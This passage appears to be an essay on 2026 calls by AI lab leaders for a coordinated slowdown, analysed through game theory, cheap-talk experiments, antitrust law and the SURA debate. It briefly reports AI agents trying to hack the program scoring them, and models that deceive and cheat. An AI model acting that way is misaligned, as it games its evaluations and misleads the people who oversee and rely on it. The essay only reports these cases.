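If both slow, the world is safer and neither falls behind, so each gets 3. If A slows alone, it gets 0, because it loses customers and researchers and still faces the danger B creates. B gets 5 for taking the market. The bottom left cell is the same outcome with the labs swapped. If both race, neither gains on the other and both face the full danger, so each gets 1.

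If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore races either way. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p and racing is worth 5p + (1 − p). Racing is better by 1 + p, so its advantage grows as A becomes more confident that B will slow. A conditional promise is empty here unless somebody enforces it, for instance with a penalty of more than 2 for racing while the other lab slows.

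**Assurance game**

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These labs care more about safety, so a joint slowdown is now worth 4 to each. Racing alone is worth only 3, because winning is less satisfying to a leader who fears what the winner might build. A lab that slows alone still gets 0, since it loses business without getting the safety it wanted. If both labs race, each still gets 1.

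A's best choice now depends on B. Slowing is worth 4p, because A gets 4 if B slows and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Slowing is better when

4p > 1 + 2p, so p > 1/2.

A lab with these payoffs will slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If both labs think the other will probably race, both will race, although each would have preferred the joint slowdown.

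The two tables could describe the same market as seen by two different executives. They differ in how much the leaders fear a catastrophe compared with how much they want to win, so revenue figures can't show which table is right. A leader who says he would slow down if everyone did is claiming to have the preferences in the second table.

### Two tests for a promise

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests a listener can apply to a statement about the speaker's plans. The statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false.

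The friends who agree by phone to meet at a station pass both tests, because each wants to go where the other will be and neither gains by sending the other to the wrong place.

A promise to slow down in the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. If B believes A and slows down, A gets 5 by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it. A also wants B to slow down whether or not A plans to do the same.

In the assurance game, the promise passes the first test because, if the other lab has slowed, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. It fails the second because a lab that plans to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 1 if its rival races, so it would make the same promise. Aumann made this objection in 1990 using the example of two hunters. If they hunt a stag together, they get 9 each, but one who tries it alone gets 0. A hunter who goes for rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the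 stag and 7 if both go for rabbits, so he wants the other to hunt the stag whatever he plans to do himself. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do."

Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. If Aumann's liar expects the other hunter to believe him, he does better by telling the truth and hunting the stag, which gets him 9 instead of 8. So to lie, he has to think he is likely enough to be believed to make the promise worthwhile, but not likely enough to risk hunting the stag himself.

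AI labs, though, may have an ordinary motive to lie, because no lab knows which table describes its rival's payoffs. A lab with the first table's payoffs would gain 4 by persuading its rival to slow while it raced. Suppose B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A has assurance payoffs. Both kinds of lab would make the same promise, so hearing it doesn't change B's estimate. That estimate is below the threshold of 1/2, so B should race.

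If B already thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A would like a joint slowdown, A's promise can help even though it reveals nothing about A's preferences, because B mainly needs to know that A expects a joint slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement, saying it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

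### What would make the promise informative

The trouble comes from d, the payoff for racing while the rival slows. The other assurance payoffs stay at 4 when both labs slow, 0 for slowing alone and 1 when both race. If d is below 4, a lab slows when 4p > dp + (1 − p), or p > 1/(5 − d), where p is the probability it assigns to its rival slowing. A lab that intends to race gets d if its rival slows and 1 if its rival races, so it gains d − 1 when the rival slows.

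| Value of racing alone (d) | Trust a lab needs before it slows (p) | What a bluffer gains if its rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | more than 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 | more than 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | more than 1/5 | −1 |

When d, the value of racing alone, falls to 1, the bluffer no longer has a reason to lie, and a lab needs only half as much trust before it slows. A leader might value racing alone this low if he thought one reckless lab was enough to lose control of AI, which would make the market it won worthless.

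At d = 0, a promise to slow down passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, because a lab that intends to race would prefer that the other lab race too. Fear of catastrophe doesn't easily produce this preference, since a second racing lab adds to the danger. Punishment could produce it, because if regulators, employees and customers all punished the only lab that refused to slow down, that lab might well wish another had refused too.

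Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over the internet suggests that he puts d quite low, but a bluffer could issue the same warning. A leader may also think it would be a disaster if a rival raced alone but tolerable if his own, more careful company did. The labs could then all agree that racing is dangerous while each leader still put his own d fairly high.

The labs also choose more than once, and this can rescue a promise even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both slow for as long as neither has cheated, and both race for ever once either has. A lab that keeps its word gets 3 in every period. A lab that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later period. If each period matters δ times as much as the one before, keeping the promise pays when

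3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat of punishment can sustain a slowdown only if the labs notice cheating and expect the race to continue long enough for punishment to hurt. Recursive self-improvement threatens the second condition. If a lead of a few months could settle the race for good, a lab that cheated at the right moment would never face the later punishment.

Farrell and Rabin considered this arrangement between two companies that dominate a market. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is self-committing if the companies are patient enough, but it isn't self-signalling, because even a company that plans to cheat gains when its rival holds back. They added that it could become self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left a company sufficiently worse off than if the two had never cooperated.

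### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested Aumann's objection with real players and small sums of money, and the results conflict.

*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reported experiments with 162 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played ten rounds with randomly chosen, anonymous partners. In the main version, one player in each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to tell the other which move they intended to make, and then both players chose. The sender was free to lie. The payoffs followed Aumann's pattern. With one set of payoffs, players got 90 each if both took the risky cooperative option and 70 each if both played safe. If only one cooperated, that player got 10 and the partner got 80.

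Players cooperated 35 per cent of the time without messages and 91 per cent of the time with them. Senders who announced cooperation kept their word 94 per cent of the time. Charness tried three sets of payoffs, in which a player needed to be between 67 and 88 per cent sure that the partner would cooperate before cooperating was the better choice. The differences in risk barely affected the results.

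He then reversed the order, so that senders chose their move before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Cooperation fell to 47 per cent, which was not statistically different from the result without messages. Of the six groups in this version, two cooperated almost always, two almost never, and two were still divided after ten rounds. Farrell had predicted that the order would matter, since a sender who has already chosen can only be trying to influence the other player.

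AI labs are probably closer to the reversed version. When the leaders spoke in September, their companies were already carrying out research plans and had committed money to computing. A call for others to slow down is more believable from a lab that has not decided on its next big training run than from one that has already started it.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much less cooperation. Their main sessions involved 160 people in Manchester, who played ten rounds by computer against a different opponent each time. In the sessions with messages, both players announced their intentions simultaneously before choosing. They compared two games that differed only in the payoffs for playing safe.

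In the first game, the safe option earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who intended to play safe had no reason to lie. When both players promised to cooperate, both did 93 per cent of the time. In the second game, the safe option earned 900 points if the other player cooperated and 700 if not, so a player who intended to play safe now had a reason to lie. Players promised to cooperate about as often as before, but when both promised, both cooperated only 25 per cent of the time.

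Talk did some harm in the second game. The share of rounds in which one player cooperated while the other played safe rose from 27 per cent without messages to 47 per cent with them. The equivalent outcome among labs is that one company slows down because it trusted a promise, and its rival pulls ahead.

A third game gave players a positive reason to tell the truth, but they still settled on the safe option. Players announced that they would cooperate only about half the time. They earned 900 points by playing safe together, and few thought another 100 was worth the risk. Honest talk may similarly fail to produce a slowdown if the labs are fairly comfortable racing.

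The difference between the Barcelona and Manchester results is hard to explain by risk alone. In both the riskiest of Charness's games and the second Manchester game, a player had to be at least 7/8 confident that the other would cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. Charness suggested that two simultaneous messages might be harder to interpret than one, that paper might be more convincing than a computer screen, or that the two groups of students expected different things of one another. If expectations can matter that much, calculating this threshold won't predict what a handful of chief executives will do.

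Talk also greatly increases cooperation in social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, even though the tables above imply that it should have no effect. The evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They are *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) and *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010). According to *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015), these two reviews found that meeting and talking raised cooperation by an average of 40 percentage points. Balliet pooled 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, with an effect of 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and only 0.46 for written messages.

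He and colleagues tried to find out why. Their subjects in Amsterdam played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got €8, but a player who betrayed a cooperative partner got €12. When players met only after choosing, 21 per cent cooperated. After two minutes of conversation in which they could not make promises, 43 per cent did, and after two minutes of unrestricted conversation, 77 per cent did. The team attributed about three quarters of the total increase in cooperation to people judging whether the other person was the cooperative type, and the rest to reluctance to break a promise.

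Short written statements of intent did far worse. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which 79 per cent of senders said they would cooperate, but only 10 per cent of all moves were cooperative.

| Game and kind of talk | Cooperative choices without talk | Cooperative choices with talk |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, one player writes before choosing (Charness) | 35% | 91% |
| Stag hunt, one player writes after choosing (Charness) | 35% | 47% |
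| Stag hunt with a reason to lie, both announce at once (Clark and colleagues) | 19% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one player writes before choosing (Charness) | No comparison | 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two minutes of free conversation (He and colleagues) | 21% | 77% |

Farrell and Rabin suggested that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes often treat it as a coordination game, because the pleasure of cooperating with someone who cooperates makes up for the money they forgo. That pleasure probably won't make up for the billions of dollars of other people's money at stake for an AI lab leader.

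### From students to companies

The subjects in these experiments earned about the price of a cheap dinner and answered to nobody, whereas chief executives answer to boards and investors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Hassabis may learn something about Amodei's character from two minutes of conversation, but much less about what Anthropic's shareholders will tolerate.

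Investors may be more patient than this implies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced a training delay and a waiting period before new models could help improve later ones. That reaction makes it easier for a lab to keep such a promise, but it also weakens the case for treating the promise as an expensive sacrifice.

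The number of labs matters too. Suppose a lab benefits from slowing only if all four of its main rivals slow as well, and it gives each the same independent chance, r, of doing so. It then needs r⁴ to be greater than 1/2, so it must be at least 84 per cent confident in each rival. After Zuckerberg's refusal to coordinate, few labs can have been that confident in Meta. Balliet did find that communication helps larger groups more than smaller ones, but nobody has a good explanation for this yet, and a large group of students is unlike five companies with thousands of employees each.

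The labs also start from unequal positions. *Communication in Games*, Agranov's review of this research, reports that talk helped much less in a stag hunt when only one player stood to gain from the cooperative outcome. A joint slowdown might suit a lab that is ahead and wants to stay there, while a lab that is behind would lose time it needs to catch up.

A more serious difference is that players in Barcelona and Manchester could tell after every round what their partner had done, whereas a lab can't see whether a rival has slowed its research or only stopped announcing it. Agranov describes a game in which one player could not always tell whether a bad result came from the partner's choice or from bad luck. Messages that partners wrote in their own words persuaded some players to trust them, but a ready-made promise supplied by the experimenters had no such effect. Four lab leaders who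 all endorse "pacing" are closer to sending the ready-made promise.

Experiments on competing sellers may be the best guide to the labs, because the sellers try to restrain competition even though each profits by undercutting the others. Agranov reports that one-sided announcements of future prices had small and usually temporary effects. In one study, such announcements raised prices only when there were just two sellers and their costs were identical. Free conversation among all the sellers raised prices even when there were more than two and their costs differed. On this evidence, posts on X by four very unequal companies should change little, but private talks could change a lot, though antitrust law makes them risky.

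### From a sentence to an offer

A rival can accept an offer only if it knows whom the offer is for, what would trigger it, what the speaker would then do and how others could check. "I would slow down if everyone did" leaves nearly all of this open. "Everyone" may include an overseas lab that nobody has asked, so the speaker can always point to one more company that hasn't agreed. "Slow down" could mean cancelling a training run or making a safety review slightly longer.

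A lab leader making a complete offer might name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, and promise that once all four had signed the same text, the leader's own lab would wait 60 days after training a model before using it to improve the next one. Evaluators inside each lab would report monthly on whether it had complied. The leader could still be bluffing, but the rivals could test the offer by signing.

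| | Hassabis to Chang, January | Amodei to Minton Beddoes, January | Amodei's essay, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parties | Partly: all the other big companies | Yes: himself and Hassabis | Partly: frontier labs in democratic countries |
| Stated trigger | Partly: everyone agrees to pause, with no sign of what counts as agreement | Yes: the United States stops selling advanced chips to China | No: the labs are to coordinate, but no event obliges any of them to start |
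| Stated action | No: he thinks he would advocate a pause | No: the two of them would work something out | Partly: limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", without a figure |
| Means of checking | No | No | Yes: embedded evaluators, if the other labs admit them too |

None of the three is an offer that a rival could have accepted. Adding up the marks would be misleading, because a single missing part can leave a rival with nothing to agree to. At Davos, Amodei named a partner and a trigger but no action. His September essay is vaguer about who must act and when, but it is more useful than the Davos remark because it covers checking, which the other parts rely on. Evaluators also lower d, which makes everyone's promises easier to believe.

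In November Amodei gave a figure for the action. According to Parekh, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on improving the next one, and Amodei asked legislators to require 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic promised to move from 14 days to 60 as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same, with evaluators checking all three, that promise would have all four parts of an offer.

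## The reading as a genuine offer to coordinate

Lab leaders can want a coordinated slowdown even if their offer is far from complete. The charitable explanation of the 2026 calls is that the leaders are frightened by how fast their industry is moving, can't slow it down individually, and are telling rivals and governments so. This explanation rests on four premises.

1. The leader believes that AI is progressing dangerously fast.
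2. If his lab slowed down alone, others would take the lead and the danger would barely fall.
3. If the leading labs slowed down together, the danger would fall a good deal.
4. He would accept what a joint slowdown costs his company in exchange for that safety.

A leader who accepts these four premises prefers a joint slowdown to the race. He also has a reason to say so in public, since rivals who think he wants to race will race too. People tend to skip the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because a leader who accepts only the other three could still choose to race if he expects to win.

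### The evidence for each premise

The best evidence for the first premise dates from before anyone could profit from it. Amodei's wish to slow down is more recent, but in his November essay he traces his concern to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, when he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One problem the paper describes is reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing its task. OpenAI's agents attempted something close to this when they tried to hack into the program that was scoring them.

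His position at the start of 2026 is more telling. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued for limited rules and warned that regulation often backfires. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" than anyone had in January. In September, eight months after describing what would change his mind, he named two developments that had convinced him. This proves less than it might, because he judged for himself whether the evidence was good enough. But if he had been planning to use AI's dangers to win heavy regulation, he would have had little reason to argue for limited rules in January.

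For the other three men, there is less evidence to support this reading. In 2023, Altman and Hassabis signed the statement about extinction when they already ran well-funded labs, and Musk signed the pause letter and founded a lab of his own.

To examine the second premise, suppose the leading lab would build a dangerous model in 12 months and its closest rival in 15. If the leader stopped for good and the rival carried on, the model would arrive three months later. But a leading lab also speeds up its rivals, who copy its methods and raise money by promising to catch it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If the rival's pace fell by a sixth without a leader to chase, it would need 18 months, and the delay would be six months. One lab's withdrawal therefore does some good, but people disagree about whether it does enough to justify giving up a leading position.

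It could also do harm. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, and that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and the whole field would adopt riskier strategies. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.)

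For the third premise, Amodei has to explain what the labs would do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and launch cyberattacks, so researchers can observe those failures and work out how to prevent them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the labs need many years. If they are right, the modest slowdown the leaders have proposed would achieve little, although a longer one might achieve more.

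Lab leaders' statements can't establish the fourth premise, because any of them can say they would put safety first, even while their company prepares to go public.

### "You are the frontier"

Most critics attack the second premise. If a lab leader means it, they say, he can slow down today.

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. He had been the White House's chief adviser on AI until March and still chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he argued that the two companies are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it." He said they should pace themselves but stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for a government approval process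 that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for the harm their products do.

Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, argued that this exposed the labs. On that view, companies that want to slow down will do so, so those that refuse to without favours from Washington wanted the favours all along, which critics call regulatory capture.

Others had said this before Sacks. In July, Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs signed the letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief reported an immediate complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves.

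Sacks is right that the labs have a choice, but he assumes that any company that won't slow down voluntarily is bluffing. A leader who sincerely wants a joint slowdown will still refuse to slow down alone if he thinks his rivals would exploit it.

Sacks's dare also has a legal problem. He told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back. He could not promise them immunity, because customers can bring antitrust cases themselves, and some did within a week. Product liability is also a weak substitute for the measures he rejected. It can make companies careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but no company could compensate people for the kind of catastrophe these leaders describe.

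### The SURA debate

In the autumn the same dispute broke out among people who already agreed that AI might kill everyone. In his essay *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander named one side's view "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which he defines as the view that a company or country that takes the danger seriously must stop building AI now, whatever its competitors do, and that employees who take it seriously must quit.

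Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, set out Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before attacking it. Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. He wants Plan A but doubts it will happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of survival lies in futures where the race continues. He argues that who leads matters a great deal in those futures, because if every careful company and engineer has quit, the careless ones will build superintelligence with nobody to restrain them. Mowshowitz accepts that many of the good outcomes may come from Plan C and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

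Alexander has since defended himself with analogies, which Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He would prefer a pause that includes governments or, failing that, one that the more careful companies arrange among themselves. If both fail, he doesn't see why the better side should surrender. He thinks war is evil but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Nor would he ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, though he would like a world without them.

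Pace replies with a story about Mexico. The government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. He has a good point, because a careful lab is building the same dangerous thing as a careless one, whereas Ukraine's army does not threaten Ukraine.

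Whether the careful lab should stay in the race depends on how much safer its AI would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a 60 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence before a reckless rival, whose system would carry a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the careful lab quits, the rival is certain to get there first, but without competition it takes more care and cuts its risk to 25 per cent.

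| Risk from the careful lab's own AI | Total risk if it stays in the race | Total risk if it quits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18% | 25% | Stay |
| 20% | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24% | 25% | Stay, barely |
| 25% | 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 30% = 27% | 25% | Quit |

The lab should stay only if its own risk is below about 22 per cent. To use this rule, a lab leader has to estimate how reckless his own company is, and he stands to lose billions of dollars if his estimate is high.

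Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar worry. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he says that in practice, Plan C means the careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for American dominance, because both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and must therefore accelerate. He also cites one of Alexander's own old essays against him, which recommended weapons that work better for people who are right, such as logical argument, over weapons that work equally well for anybody, such as violence. Racing is like violence in this respect, because every lab can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and all of them will race if they act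 on that belief.

Buterin's objection also makes sincerity hard to judge, because until the final pause, a company that sincerely follows Plan C behaves just like one that only wants to win.

Mowshowitz puts the burden of proof on the labs, arguing that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also doubts that Alexander's two plans conflict as much as Alexander thinks. He thinks staff who resign and raise the alarm help win a global pause by drawing attention to the danger. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even without a pause, though he admits that extreme ones could hurt. The leaders' September agreement offers him some support because it came days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, although Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind.

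In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, without conditions. He calculates that if humans are six model generations from losing control of AI, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay that loss by 84 days in all. He finds it inexcusable that Amodei recommends waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them until competitors do.

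Häggström's principle is a good objection to Amodei, though it doesn't refute Alexander, who thinks the result would be more dangerous if a careful lab left the race. A lab that waited 60 days on its own would lose ground but stay in the race, so Alexander's argument against leaving hardly applies to it.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests that one lab stop its frontier training runs, on terms that suit its own organisation, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If the other labs don't follow, it resumes. The lab would risk a limited part of its lead, and it would find out whether its rivals would respond instead of assuming that they wouldn't.

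Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is easier than a pause to get from a company. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really slowed, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A sincere lab would find his proposal harder to refuse than full SURA, because the usual excuse, that stopping alone means losing for good, doesn't apply to it.

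### China

The obstacle Amodei stresses most is China. He would let the democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) quotes him as arguing that Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

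Amodei had endorsed this argument before September. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American labs. Anthropic has also published an argument that democracies must stay ahead.

But the argument has been very convenient for the industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper ad just after Trump's inauguration telling him that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat of China winning in an essay against AI safety regulation. People can sincerely believe something that serves their interests, though they usually examine such beliefs less closely.

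Even if Amodei is right about China, his rule allows the American labs to slow down. If they are six months ahead, they can take up to six months longer without falling behind. The rule also has little to do with one lab slowing alone. If Anthropic were in front and stopped while OpenAI kept going, the American lead would shrink only by the distance between the two companies. The "geopolitical adversaries" he cited at Davos are a reason for the democracies not to stop altogether, but they don't explain why Anthropic could not slow down.

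Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a lead of a few months. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The United States could therefore give up part of its lead to work on safety and regain it later. Parrack adds that the lead is unreliable while China might steal the models, and that a slower pace would give the labs time to secure them. His case would weaken if export controls failed and China caught up in chips.

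Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what Amodei means by a lead. One country might have the best model and the other more factories, robots and drones. He warns that a huge American advantage could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and tempt it to attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI. He also complains that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control but assumes that China's AI would obey its government. This is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes covers both possibilities.

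Amodei treats China mainly as a limit on how far the democracies can slow, but Lifland thinks the main aim of a slowdown should be an agreement with China. He objects that if making superintelligence safe takes many years and the American lead is much shorter, slowing down by the length of the lead will not be enough, and the United States will probably need such an agreement. He therefore wants the American labs to pause first, to signal that they are serious, and negotiate afterwards.

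Nobody knows how Beijing would respond. Chinese leaders might take a pause as proof that the Americans really are afraid of the technology, or they might welcome the extra time and see less reason to sign an agreement. Lifland's threat to resume development is meant to discourage the second response. The two governments can at least agree on small things. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, though a hotline would do much less than a limit on the pace of development.

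### Antitrust law

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four labs agreed to improve their models more slowly, a court might well treat that as a conspiracy to give customers less. Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver for some kinds of coordination. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, pointed out that the labs have nobody in Europe to ask for a waiver, so an American one might not protect them everywhere. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

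When Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption, he and Amodei were partly talking about different things. A lab can monitor its agents, admit evaluators and delay its models on its own without violating antitrust law. The legal risk begins when rivals agree on how fast to develop AI.

That risk materialized on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs inferred a pact from statements too vague for any rival to accept as an offer. They may well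 lose, but the companies' lawyers now have a reason to discourage the specific private talks that a real agreement would require.

Several experts still think the labs are asking for too much. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose other ways to organise safety talks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and he describes several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

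Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a private agreement between labs to slow down, but a poor excuse for a lab that takes no steps on its own. A leader who wanted a joint slowdown could ask regulators what the law already allows instead of asking for an exemption. They could also support a law that set the same limit for every lab, which would make a private agreement unnecessary.

### The administration

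Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within days. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) describes a storm of Truth Social posts about winning and agrees with the president's instincts. Vice-President JD Vance found it notable that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). The administration later dismissed the companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors.

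This is a real obstacle, because only the government can grant a waiver, pass a binding limit or negotiate with China. But lab leaders risk little by asking a government that is sure to refuse, and would risk more if it might agree. They can call for strict laws, take credit for asking, and carry on as before when nothing happens.

The refusal was also less complete than it first looked. Before the end of September, the White House had signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, which Amodei says recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The simplest step, a company postponing its own product, didn't require permission from Trump, Beijing or an antitrust court. Yet four days after Amodei's essay, TechRadar observed that nobody involved had said which forthcoming model would arrive later because of it.

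### What a sincere lab would do

If the calls are a genuine offer, the labs should already be doing what they can alone without falling far behind, such as giving evaluators access, improving their security and accepting short delays. They should also replace general support for pacing with a figure, a date and a list of the companies that have to agree.

This reading gives a more specific prediction about how a lab reacts when a rival slows down first. If OpenAI stops a training run, a lab that wants a joint slowdown will take a matching step, or at least avoid using the pause to get ahead, while a lab that is bluffing will speed up. A sincere lab will also help remove the obstacles to coordination. When regulators offer guidance, it will use it to start talks, and when Congress drafts a limit on the pace of AI development, its lobbyists will support the draft in private as firmly as its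 chief executive does in essays.

A lab could sincerely offer to coordinate without being willing to stop for years while the others continue, so the absence of a long unilateral pause is weak evidence against this reading. A lab that follows Plan C may race hard now and sincerely intend to pause later. But it should be willing to say in advance which capabilities or warning signs would make it pause, because otherwise it can always decide that it isn't time yet.

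## The reading as reputational hedging

Sceptics who see the 2026 calls as reputational hedging think the leaders spoke to limit later blame or keep an audience content, whatever they did afterwards. A leader who asked everyone to slow down can point to that request if AI causes a disaster, and he has given up nothing if it doesn't. If he never says in advance what would make him pause, he can go on promising to pause for years and may benefit from the promise throughout. In the most cynical version, he makes his promise depend on every other lab agreeing because he expects at least one to refuse.

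A leader can hedge without lying. He may believe everything he says about the danger and prefer slower progress, but have no plan to bring it about. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If he is right, these executives did not invent the danger, but they could still be hedging.

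A made-up example shows why the condition matters so much. Suppose a leader gains 2 in goodwill by promising to slow down if everyone else does. If everyone else agrees, he has to keep the promise, which costs a hedger 50 in lost business. A sincere leader also loses 50 but values the added safety at 60, so keeping the promise leaves him 10 ahead.

| Chance that everyone else agrees | Hedger's expected gain from promising | Sincere leader's expected gain |
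|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 |
| 4% | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 |
| 20% | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

When the chance of the condition being met is 1 per cent, both leaders make the promise, so it doesn't help a listener tell them apart. But the hedger wants that chance to stay below 4 per cent, so he has a reason to keep the condition hard to meet. The sincere leader gains as the chance rises, so he will try to shorten the list of companies that have to agree.

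### Staff and recruits

A lab's researchers can hurt it faster than any other audience, because they can take their skills to a rival. In late July, many of them signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for a way to slow down. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous. Their request to Washington was meant to give society "the option to buy time". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, pointed out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, which was easy because neither had to change its plans.

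The letter was an unusual way to pressure management because much of management signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But some signatories wanted more than a request to Washington. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The day after the letter came out, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

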